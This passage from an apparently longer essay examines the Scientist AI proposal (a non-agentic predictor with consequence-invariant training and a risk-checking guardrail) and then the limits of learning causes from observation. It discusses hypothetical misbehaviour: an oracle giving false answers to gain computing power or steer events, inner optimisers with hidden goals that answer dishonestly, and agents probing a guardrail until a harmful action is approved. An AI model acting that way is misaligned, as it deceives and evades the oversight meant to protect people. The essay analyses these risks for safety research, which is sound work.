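The other pressure is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to compute and which data to gather. Suppose a learner has to find, to within a thousandth, the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs on the order of a thousand answers if the points are random, but only ten if it can choose each point, because it can then halve the remaining interval every time. Gwern finds the same advantage in networks that choose which parts of an input to process, how long to compute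 and which examples to train on. An agent can also decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting is useless.

Most of the choices on Gwern's list do not affect the process that generates the data. A network that spends longer on a hard sentence, or picks its next example from a fixed archive, changes only its own computation. AlphaGo learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, but it needed no new facts about the world because the rules of Go were known. A medical trial, by contrast, creates data that would not otherwise exist. Gwern's argument therefore shows that a good predictor has to make many internal choices, but it supports agency, in the sense of intervening in the world, only where the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

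### Three ingredients of agency

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and favour behaviour that leads to them. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, so removing any one should make it much less dangerous. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

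One test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this test, a classifier trained in the standard way, to give the observed labels a high probability, has no goal. A classifier whose training gives one class double weight does have a preference, and will give that class a probability of about 18% when its actual chance is 10%.

The adaptation test that Kenton and colleagues proposed does not count the lopsided classifier as an agent, because the classifier would make the same forecasts even if those forecasts had different effects. Fornasiere and colleagues' criterion still detects the classifier's bias. It is therefore a stricter standard for a neutral predictor, but a less convincing account of what a goal is, because the bias need not serve any purpose.

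The design has a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them without bias, much as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

### Separating facts from claims

A model trained to continue human text learns what people would write, including text in which they pursue goals, flatter and deceive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore begin by changing the data. They turn every record into a true-or-false statement and mark it as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records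 that a particular source said something, along with the place and date. Anything doubtful counts as a communication act.

For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than stating the claim itself as fact. That record is true whether or not the claim is. The predictor treats the truth of the claim as a hidden variable and assigns it a probability. Each time it explains why someone made a claim, it has to evaluate whether the claim is true, along with other possible reasons for making it.

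This allows the predictor to discount repetition. If ten independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 for each witness, or by about 58 in total. The odds don't change when ten members of a group repeat its doctrine, if they would do so whether or not it was true. A user can then ask about the world by phrasing a question as a statement of fact, instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

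Bengio and colleagues expect the factual phrasing to keep its intended meaning even in areas such as history or psychology, where a critic might doubt this because nearly all the data are claims. They argue that a single fact can explain many claims in different contexts, so a model that compresses the data well should represent the fact. They present this as an assumption that researchers need to test.

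Bengio and colleagues also give only requirements, not an algorithm, for the step that marks text as fact or claim. This step matters because the predictor treats every record as certain. Other evidence can outweigh a false claim recorded as a claim, but not one recorded as a fact. Somebody also has to decide whether to record a measurement reported in a journal as a fact or as a claim by the people who reported it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare mistakes, and recommend checks on the data and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

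### A fixed target for training

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The designers start with a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, which favours models with short descriptions, and condition it on the marked dataset Dₙ. For a statement y in a context x, the ideal answer is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Nobody can calculate this exactly, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it. The training loss reaches its minimum, zero, only if Q agrees with Pₙ on every query. The network can produce an answer directly or average its answers over several sets of hypotheses from the generator. For example, it might evaluate the steps of a proposed proof before evaluating the mathematical conjecture itself.

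Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor *honest* because the answer it aims for depends on the data, the prior and the class of models, not on the effects of giving that answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong, since misleading data will produce a misleading posterior.

The posterior can also contain detailed models of agents, including malicious ones, without the predictor sharing their goals. The imitators that Ortega and colleagues studied carried out the actions they predicted an expert would take, whereas this predictor only answers questions. If it predicts that a person would lie, nothing in its design makes it lie as a result.

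### Training that ignores consequences

Even with a fixed target, training can select predictors for something other than how close they come to it. In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers had imagined training an oracle by rewarding it for the accuracy of its future predictions. Such an oracle might give false answers now to obtain more computing power, or to make the world simpler and easier to predict.

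Bengio and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant training*. Training must not reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers, whether through the loss, the rule for updating the network or the choice of which version to keep. Suppose a developer deploys ten versions of a forecaster for a month and keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts. This breaks the rule because a version could have won by influencing events. The developer may instead compare the versions on archived data. Developers may also later add records of what happened after deployment to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, provided they use those records only as ordinary data for the predictor to explain.

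The predictor can still learn about consequences under this rule. The design treats releasing a prediction as an intervention, so one can ask for the probability of an event given do(release the answer q). As in the Bayesian control rule, the answer may change what the predictor expects to happen next, but not what it believes about the past. The training signal must not flow back from the imagined effects to the predictor.

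The paper also states the requirement mathematically. Some ways of relabelling possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after such a relabelling, with the labels swapped.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and any released forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the real chance of a step to the right. Every such forecast is accurate, so accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering the counter. But swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts for positions z and −z must add up to 1. A predictor that steered toward +10 would give 3/4 at both 5 and −5, which adds up to 1.5, so it is not consequence-invariant. A predictor that steered toward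 0 would give 1/4 at 5 and 3/4 at −5, and would meet this condition.

The protection therefore depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse. The formal requirement applies to the training process, not to the network at every stage of training, since a randomly initialised network makes lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for later work.

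### The guardrail

Ordinary software, which the paper calls the *scaffold*, stands between the predictor and the user and decides what to release. It uses the predictor to assess the risk of its own answers. For a harmful event H that the designers have specified, the scaffold calculates

log-odds of H if it releases the answer − log-odds of H if it withholds the answer.

The scaffold withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 1% without the answer. If the answer would raise that chance to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the scaffold withholds it. If the answer would raise the chance only to 1.1%, the log-odds rise by 0.10 and the scaffold releases it.

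The guardrail chooses outputs based on their effects, which the predictor must not do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is acceptable because people can read and audit the guardrail's rule. They aim to keep agency out of the learned parameters, not the whole system.

Limiting how much each answer raises the risk of harm does not limit the total risk from many answers. If the increases in the example added up, ten answers that each passed the check would raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 2.6%. The paper therefore has to assume separately that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if it used the ideal posterior.

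### What the safety theorem bounds

With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and if the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. Real training stops before the limit, so the main theorem concerns the chance that training has produced a *dangerous* predictor by any given step. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering.

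Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. They then prove that

P(dangerous predictor at step t) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

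In each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C times the initial share, which is at most R. Averaging over the bands proves the bound. It is harder to justify the two assumptions that make the bound small: that dangerous predictors are rare at initialisation, and that nothing in training favours them.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail protects users of a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each of them. If each misjudgment had a 1% chance and all 10,000 were independent, the chance of them all happening would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

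The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and it is a poor estimate for neural networks, whose errors are seldom independent. The same parameters produce all 10,000 judgments. If one predictor in 1,000 had learned that a certain form of manipulation is harmless, one in 1,000 might make all the errors, without needing a plan or a memory of earlier conversations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors may not be rare if they lie along directions in which many networks with similar losses differ.

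The intuition also covers fewer networks than the assumption. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that not much evil could come from a randomly initialised network. This is true of a typical random network, which can hardly do anything, but the assumption requires R to be small in every band, including those with very low loss. Random networks land in such a band extremely rarely, and one that does is as accurate as a well-trained network. The harmlessness of typical random networks is therefore little evidence of what share of these accurate ones would be dangerous.

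The case for a small C rests on consequence invariance. If the effects of releasing an answer never influence training, then training does not directly favour predictors that cause harm. It could still favour them by accident if features that help reduce the loss are also common in dangerous predictors. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

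A common objection to training any capable predictor is that it might contain an *inner optimiser*, a process in its parameters that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. Such a process might give honest answers except where a false one would serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to support its conclusions with stated hypotheses, and that inconsistent probabilities increase the loss. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in language. For that case, they rely on the claim that a hidden goal would require a rare pattern of errors which training does not favour. The theorem therefore shows how unlikely inner optimisers would be if the two assumptions held, but it doesn't provide independent evidence against them.

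The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. If the data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that recommends it can count as safe. The paper does not cover errors of this kind, misuse by people, attempts to rig the data or the prior, or interactions among several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper reports no experiments with a trained system. According to Bengio, the guarantees require training from scratch, so they would not apply to a system adapted from an existing language model.

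### Building an agent from the predictor

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The predictor supplies P(y | do(a)) for each available action a, and the program supplies the goal and carries out the best action. This is Karnofsky's agent, with the two steps in separate pieces of software.

When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this criticism, Bengio replied that he intends to build such an agent. He said he had overemphasized the non-agentic predictor when presenting the idea, although companies want agents. He sees the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and later as the basis for an agent with similar guarantees.

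Using the predictor as a guardrail answers the complaint that it would be useless, but an agent's search can find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, at random. An agent that tries 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The predictor can therefore fail even if its errors follow no coordinated pattern.

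Bengio recognises this danger and proposes using the same network as both agent and guardrail, trained so that the agent does not exploit cases in which the guardrail is uncertain. The guardrail would also reject questions when it estimated that its answer would be unreliable. These measures should help with errors where the network's uncertainty is high, but not with confident ones. The 2026 paper does not extend its theorem to agents built on the predictor, and LawZero describes such agents as a subject of current research.

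### Who chooses the experiments?

Gwern's argument about data is harder to answer than the economic one, because it concerns the predictor's purpose, which is to understand the world. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI would average over them and have no drive to find out which is true. A scientist would look for an experiment to decide between them.

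Karnofsky had already considered this problem. His tool treats its data as fixed, but it can report what further data would help and why, and people decide whether to collect them. He thought people could gradually let it skip parts of the review as those parts proved reliable.

Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a similar answer and included a way to calculate which experiment would help most. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90% chance if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. In another, the chances are 60% and 40%. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the first experiment and 0.03 for the second. A predictor can supply all the probabilities in this calculation without having the goal of finding out which theory is true. A person or a separate agent can then choose the experiment, while the guardrail rules out harmful ones.

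In Bengio and colleagues' paper, the scaffold may also search databases or run programs to improve an answer. The predictor only conditions on the results, and training must not reward it for using these searches and programs to influence the world. Running an experiment changes the process under study, which looking something up in an archive need not do, so the combination of predictor and experimenter is an agent even if the predictor is not. Gwern is right that the combination can learn things the predictor alone cannot, but this doesn't show that the same component must both explain the data and choose them.

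Even when the two are separated, the predictor's mistakes can still affect which experiments are run. Suppose B is true, but the predictor assigns 99% probability to A. It will then value the first experiment at only 0.02 bits, so a laboratory that follows its recommendations will probably spend its money elsewhere. The next predictor will then be trained on a dataset that lacks the result most likely to correct the error. This can happen without any hidden goal and without breaking the rule of consequence-invariant training. An experimenter who sometimes tests claims the predictor rates as nearly certain would have a better chance of discovering the mistake.

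## Whether observation alone can reveal causes

Even a very good predictor usually cannot work out causes from existing records alone, so a laboratory may still need experiments. In the table of the two coins, for example, three different causal models give the same probabilities. People do learn causes from records, but only by making assumptions about the process that generates the data, and an agent acting in that process can make some of the most common assumptions false.

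### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model with at least two observed variables, there is another model with the same observational distribution but a different interventional distribution. So without assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions.

The *causal hierarchy theorem* also covers the step from interventions to counterfactuals. A higher level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one for a given model if every model that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Models with any such collapse exist, but according to the theorem they have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

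The proof handles the step from observation to intervention by constructing a rival model. If the observed variables depend on each other at all, the rival has a single hidden variable that determines all of them, so setting one does not change the others. If they are independent, the rival contains an influence that never appears in the records. For example, suppose treatment and recovery are independent and each has a 50% chance. The rival model has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. A patient gets the treatment if the coins match, and recovers if U₁ is 1. The treatment would also cure patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never get it because their coins do not match. In the records, treatment and recovery are still independent and half of all patients recover, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%.

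Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference from observations is still possible but requires assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) show that any assumption that would generally allow someone to infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, even if the order of the variables in time is known. Observations also cannot confirm an assumption that excludes one of two models with the same observational distribution, just as more records could not distinguish the models of the two coins. Data can still refute an assumption, for instance when no straight line fits a relationship that an analyst assumed was linear.

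### A gap of a hundred bits

The theorem leaves open how much information is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures this gap as the length of the shortest program that outputs the results of every intervention on a single variable, given the observational distribution and the number of variables.

In the main example, a fair coin determines two layers of variables. With ten variables in each layer, it works as follows:

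- Each variable in layer A copies the coin.
- Each variable in layer B is 1 if the coin and all the A variables connected to it are 1, and otherwise 0.

Each of the 100 possible connections between the layers can be present or absent, so there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible causal graphs. When nobody intervenes, all 21 variables are 0 or all are 1, with equal probability, whatever the connections are. This completely describes the observations, and the description would be just as short for layers of a thousand variables. But the results of interventions depend on all 100 connections, and for most graphs no program much shorter than 100 bits can produce them.

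An experimenter can find the right graph with ten intervention settings by holding each A variable at 0 in turn. This forces every B variable connected to that A variable to 0, while the other B variables still follow the coin. When the coin comes up 1, the B variables that are 0 are exactly the ones connected to the A variable held at 0, so each setting takes two runs on average. In the worst case, fewer settings would not be enough, because each one reveals at most one bit about each of the ten B variables.

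More observations would not help. Someone who recorded all 21 variables a billion times would learn the results of a billion coin tosses and nothing about the connections. If every graph is equally likely, a learner with only these records has at most one chance in 2^100 of getting all the interventions right.

Better compression would not help either. Under every graph, each observation that occurs has a probability of 1/2 and so takes 1 bit to encode, and no code can do better on average. Counting the bits that describe the graph breaks the tie, but it favours the same easily described graph, such as the one with no connections, whichever graph is true.

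*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) separates situations that have not yet occurred in the data from situations that occur only if someone intervenes. More data can fill in only the first kind. For the second, the paper proves an *observational floor*. Among the candidate models that fit the data perfectly, at least one would, if true, make a learner with only observations wrong about interventions at least half as often as the two most different candidates disagree about them.

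They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did.

Emadi's example is extreme because the copying never fails. Suppose each A variable failed to copy the coin once in 1,000 times, independently of everything else. Occasionally an A variable would be 0 while the coin was 1, and the B variables connected to it would also be 0. An observer who knew which layer was which could then learn the connections from enough records, because these accidental failures would serve as experiments. The best argument that observation can reveal causes relies on accidents like these.

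### What assumptions can recover

Patterns of independence between variables are one source of evidence about causes. Suppose X and Y are unrelated fair coins, and a lamp M lights if at least one of them comes up 1. Knowing X alone doesn't help predict Y. But if the lamp is lit, X is 1 with probability 2/3, and learning that Y is 1 lowers this to 1/2. In a chain where X influences M and M influences Y, X and Y are instead dependent, but become independent once M is known.

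Two assumptions allow an analyst to infer causes from such patterns. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes the *causal Markov condition* as "no correlation without causation" and *faithfulness* as "no causation without correlation". More exactly, the Markov condition holds if variables are independent whenever the causal graph implies that they should be, and faithfulness holds if they are independent only in those cases.

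A standard procedure begins by linking every pair of variables. It then removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or once some other variables are known. In the lamp example, it removes the link between the two coins, X and Y. If the lamp, M, were a cause of either coin, X and Y would be dependent when M was unknown. They are independent in that case, so the arrows must run from both coins to the lamp.

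In the chain, the procedure finds the links but not their directions. The same independences would hold if the chain ran from Y to X, or if M caused both X and Y. Possible hidden common causes limit the conclusions further. The lamp's pattern would still show that M does not cause X or Y, but it would not show that X influences M, because a hidden cause could influence both X and M.

Even under these assumptions, any ordering of the variables may fit if every pair has a direct link, because there are then no independences to use. Emadi shows that even with faithfulness, independent noise and a positive probability for every combination of values, the gap can be about log₂(n!) bits for n variables, or about 65 bits for 21 variables.

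The shape of the noise can settle directions that independences leave open. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also −1 or 1. The analyst fits a straight line in each direction and looks at the *residual*, the part that the line fails to predict. When predicting Y from X, the best line is Y = X. The residual is the noise, which is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whatever X is. When predicting X from Y, the best line is X = Y/2, with these residuals:

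| Y | Possible values of X | Residual, X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

When X is regressed on Y, the residual is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y. No linear model with independent noise therefore fits from Y to X, so the analyst concludes that X causes Y. If X and the noise were both Gaussian, the residual would be independent in both directions and the method could not identify the direction. Ibeling and Icard note that if all relationships are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes, observations determine the whole model. The test also works for many curved relationships, as long as the noise is additive and independent of the cause.

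Emadi mentions that observations also determine the graph in Gaussian models if the errors are independent and have equal variance. With two variables, the effect has the larger variance because it includes variation from the cause as well as its own error. The equal-variance assumption is fragile, since changing the units of one variable can reverse the answer.

None of these methods contradicts the hierarchy theorem, because the analyst assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause, which could produce the same joint distribution. The argument for trusting the result is that an unrelated process would be unlikely to leave perfectly independent residuals in one direction.

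Knowing the causal graph in advance helps most. Suppose the clinic's records include age, and an analyst knows that age is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. The effect of giving everyone a treatment is then the average of its recovery rates at each age, weighted by how many of all the patients are that age:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, age) × P(age).

This formula fails in the original clinic because the records have no data on younger patients taking treatment 0, which the physicians gave only to the oldest fifth of patients. If the physicians had departed from their rule for one patient in ten, chosen at random, the records would cover both treatments at every age, and the formula would give the correct rates of 40% and 30%.

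*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods that find such a formula for any graph whenever one exists. In Emadi's terms, knowing the graph reduces the gap to a constant if the noise is independent and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Hidden common causes can widen the gap again. Emadi constructs 1,024 models of 20 variables that have the same observations and the same graph, including the same pairs with hidden common causes, but differ in the effects of interventions.

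The graph itself has to come from a source such as earlier experiments or knowledge of how the system works. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the adage "no causes in, no causes out" from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright.

### Does the causal direction give the shorter description?

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose a more general way to choose between graphs that imply the same independences. Their idea is that nature chooses the distribution of a cause separately from the mechanism that produces the effect, as in the earlier example of altitude and temperature. If X causes Y, the descriptions of P(X) and P(Y | X) then have nothing in common. Writing one after the other gives the shortest description of the joint distribution, up to a constant:

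K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. In the other direction, P(Y) and P(X | Y) each depend on both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism, so describing them separately repeats some information. The rule is to choose the direction with the shorter total.

In the example with the values −1 and 1, the description from cause to effect is "toss a coin for X, toss another, and add them". The description from effect to cause is "Y is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and X is then −1, a fair toss or 1". The second description is longer, and its parts fit together more neatly than one would expect by chance. If the three values of Y were equally likely and the rule for X stayed the same, the noise Y − X would no longer be independent of X.

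A preference for short descriptions does not by itself favour either causal direction. Describing a string x, and then a string y using the shortest description of x, takes the same number of bits as starting with y, up to a constant. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that, because of this symmetry, the algorithmic version of the Markov condition can narrow the choice only to a set of graphs that imply the same independences. Narrowing it further requires describing the two parts separately, without using one to shorten the other, and assuming that they are unrelated only in the true causal direction. The conclusion depends on this assumption. In the table of the two coins, even the assumption doesn't help, because both directions have equally short descriptions.

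Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so practical methods use substitutes. *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) uses regression models to estimate the description length in each direction, while *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses Bayesian compression. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* objects that the Kolmogorov argument is only a philosophical foundation for such methods. The argument does not guarantee that the direction with the shorter estimate is correct.

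### Compressing data from several environments

Data from several places or periods can break ties that remain in a single table. Suppose Y copies X with a 10% chance of error in every country, but the chance that X is 1 varies:

| Country | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) | P(X=1 given Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
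| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

A program that computes Y from X can store the two middle columns once and reuse them for every country. For ten countries, it needs 12 numbers, ten for X and two for the shared rule. A program that computes X from Y needs three numbers per country, or 30.

Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, build a theory on this kind of saving. They add the length of each program to the length of the data encoded with it, and choose the program with the smallest total. This does not require knowing which mechanisms differ between environments, or assuming that the distributions have a particular form. X *algorithmically causes* Y if the chosen program has a step that computes Y's probabilities from X and no step that computes X's probabilities from Y. They prove that, for certain ways of encoding programs,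 programs that reuse a few mechanisms are shorter. They also suggest that large language models may acquire reusable rules through compression, for instance that things fall at a certain rate if they are on Earth.

Liang and colleagues present this as a weaker definition of causality, for cases where the data cannot identify the true graph. Algorithmic causality is a property of the chosen program, and there is no true answer to compare it with. It also depends on how programs are encoded. A scheme that stores every joint distribution as a full table of the same length gives no reason to choose one causal structure over another.

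Suppose a hidden Z causes both X and Y, as in one of the models of the two coins, and the countries differ only in how often Z is 1. The table above and the shortest program for the observed variables would be the same. X would still algorithmically cause Y, but setting X by hand would not change Y. Data from several environments can therefore rule out the simple model in which Y causes X, unless that model's mechanisms changed in a coordinated way. It does not rule out a hidden common cause.

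The paper's experiments are small, and they test the trade-off between the two lengths more than the discovery of causes. In one, the researchers generated data for ten environments, with a fixed rule for Y and up to seven different distributions for X. The more samples each environment had, the more distributions the shortest description used. But the researchers assumed in this experiment that X causes Y. In another, with linear Gaussian models that fit equally well in both directions, the shortest description used fewer mechanisms than the process that generated the data.

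### A thermostat in the data

Faithfulness and the independence of mechanisms are both plausible when nothing is trying to keep a variable steady. A thermostat violates both. Measure temperatures as differences from the thermostat's setting, and suppose that

indoor = outdoor + heating,
heating = −outdoor + error.

Outdoor temperature has a variance of 100 and the thermostat's error a variance of 1. Each added unit of heat raises the indoor temperature by one degree. But the thermostat adds heat only when the weather takes it away, so the indoor temperature is just the error. Heating has a variance of 101, and its covariance with the indoor temperature is 1, so their correlation is 1/√101, or about 0.1:

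| Cause and effect | Effect of one added unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature on heating | −1 | −0.995 |
| Outdoor temperature on indoor, with heating held fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Heating on indoor temperature | 1 | 0.10 |

An analyst who fits a line to heating and indoor temperature alone will estimate that a unit of heat warms the room by 0.01 degrees. The estimate gets worse as the thermostat gets better. If the error had a variance of 0.01, the correlation would be 0.01, and it would take about 40,000 independent records to distinguish it from zero with reasonable confidence. Economists call this problem "Friedman's thermostat", after Milton Friedman. If a central bank keeps inflation steady, its policy will show little correlation with inflation, however strongly it affects inflation.

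A procedure that assumes faithfulness will go wrong here even with unlimited data. Outdoor and indoor temperature are independent, so it removes the link between them. Both are correlated with heating, and they become dependent once heating is known. This is the same pattern as the two coins and the lamp, so the procedure returns a model in which outdoor and indoor temperature each influence heating, and heating influences neither. In this model, indoor temperature varies on its own with a variance of 1, and heating equals indoor minus outdoor temperature. The model fits the data perfectly but wrongly predicts that turning up the heating would not warm the room.

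Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, explains that observations cannot reveal failures of this kind, because a false graph is faithful to them. The usual defence of faithfulness is that two influences cancel exactly only for a set of parameter values with measure zero. Weinberger replies that this makes cancellation improbable only under further assumptions about the probability of different values. In one of his examples, city planners improve the roads, expect people to drive faster, and hire just enough police to prevent any rise in fatal accidents. A thermostat likewise has a response of −1 because it is meant to cancel the effect of the weather. The defence is reasonable only when the values have not been adjusted by a designer, an organism or evolution to hold something constant.

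Real thermostats respond to indoor temperature, which makes the problem harder. Kennaway simulated a controller that keeps changing its output until the variable it controls reaches the desired value. The controlled variable had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the outside disturbance, although both influence it directly. Kennaway judged both figures indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance have no direct link, but their correlation was −0.999. Changing the controller's parameters or running the simulation for longer did not remove the pattern. The feedback loop also violates a common assumption in causal discovery, that no variable influences itself through others.

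Measures of dependence more sensitive than correlation do not always help. The current through a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage changes, so the voltage determines it completely. But Kennaway shows that if the voltage varies randomly and smoothly, samples of the two taken at long enough intervals contain almost no information about the connection, and that only measurements close together in time reveal it.

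An analyst who already knows the causal graph can do better. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) points out that in the simple thermostat model, regressing indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and heating recovers the true effects as long as control is imperfect, because the thermostat's errors act as small accidental experiments. But this requires measuring everything the thermostat compensates for. Suppose that unrecorded sunshine and visitors account for 10 of the 100 units of variance. The thermostat still cancels them, and the regression now estimates the effect of a unit of heat as 1/11, or 0.09 degrees. The method based on non-Gaussian noise does not assume faithfulness, so it can also handle exact cancellation if the indoor temperature has some noise of its own. But it too requires records of all the common causes, and its basic form does not allow feedback.

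Preferring the shorter model works no better than assuming faithfulness. The false model is slightly shorter than the true one because it does not have to specify how the thermostat responds to the weather. Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate fails here because it assumes independent mechanisms, and the thermostat's response is the weather's effect on the room with the sign reversed. Kenton and colleagues made the same point about the mouse, whose decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. An agent that adapts to its environment creates shared information between mechanisms, which the compression argument assumes is absent in the causal direction.

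Data from several houses would help distinguish the two models if some of the thermostats were broken. In a house where the heating runs at random, indoor temperature rises and falls with both the heating and the weather, and the false model no longer fits. Data from houses that differ only in their weather or in how precise their thermostats are would fit both models equally well.

Weinberger does not think such cases undermine causal inference, because a model can be right about one timescale and wrong about another. When the thermostat is running, a cold day leaves the indoor temperature unchanged, so the missing correlation correctly reflects the weather's effect over a whole day. But it misleads someone who wants to know how the heating affects the temperature, or what a cold day would do if the heating failed.

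Kennaway recommends testing for a controller by disturbing something that ought to change the variable. If the variable hardly moves, something is probably holding it steady. But even an experiment can be confusing for someone who doesn't know a controller is present. A candle placed next to a thermostat makes the furnace run less, so the rest of the room gets colder. An experimenter who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles.

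## Whether a learner must make its own interventions

Intervening is often the surest way to find out what causes what, but it doesn't follow that the learner has to do the intervening. Someone who says that a learner must act on the world could mean any of three things:

- Causal knowledge requires interventions, or assumptions strong enough to replace them.
- The learner must carry out the interventions itself.
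- The learner must choose each intervention in the light of earlier results.

The causal hierarchy theorem supports the claim that learning the effects of interventions requires either data from interventions or causal assumptions. Separate arguments are needed to show that the learner must intervene itself, or that it must choose each intervention based on earlier results. A student who reads the report of a drug trial learns from interventions without giving anyone a drug, and a laboratory that works through a fixed list of experiments intervenes without adapting its choices.

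### Interventions without agents

Philosophers disagree about whether the idea of a cause depends on the idea of an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares two theories that tie causes to manipulation. According to the agency theory, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. For example, when air pressure falls, a barometer's needle drops and a storm often follows. If someone moves the needle by hand, its position no longer predicts storms, so the needle does not cause them.

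The encyclopedia gives two cases in which a free action leads to the wrong answer about what causes what. Someone might check the air pressure and freely decide to set the barometer needle to match it, and the needle would still predict storms without causing them. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because of the placebo effect of being treated, so their recovery would depend on the doctor's action but not on the drug.

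The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* theory deals with these cases by listing what a manipulation has to be like. Suppose the question is whether X causes Y. A process I that changes X is an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- I alone determines X, so X's usual causes no longer influence it.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. (The placebo effect breaks this condition.)
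- I is not itself an effect of something that influences Y by a route that bypasses X. (Setting the needle to match the air pressure breaks this one.)
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from any that lie between I and Y on the route through X.

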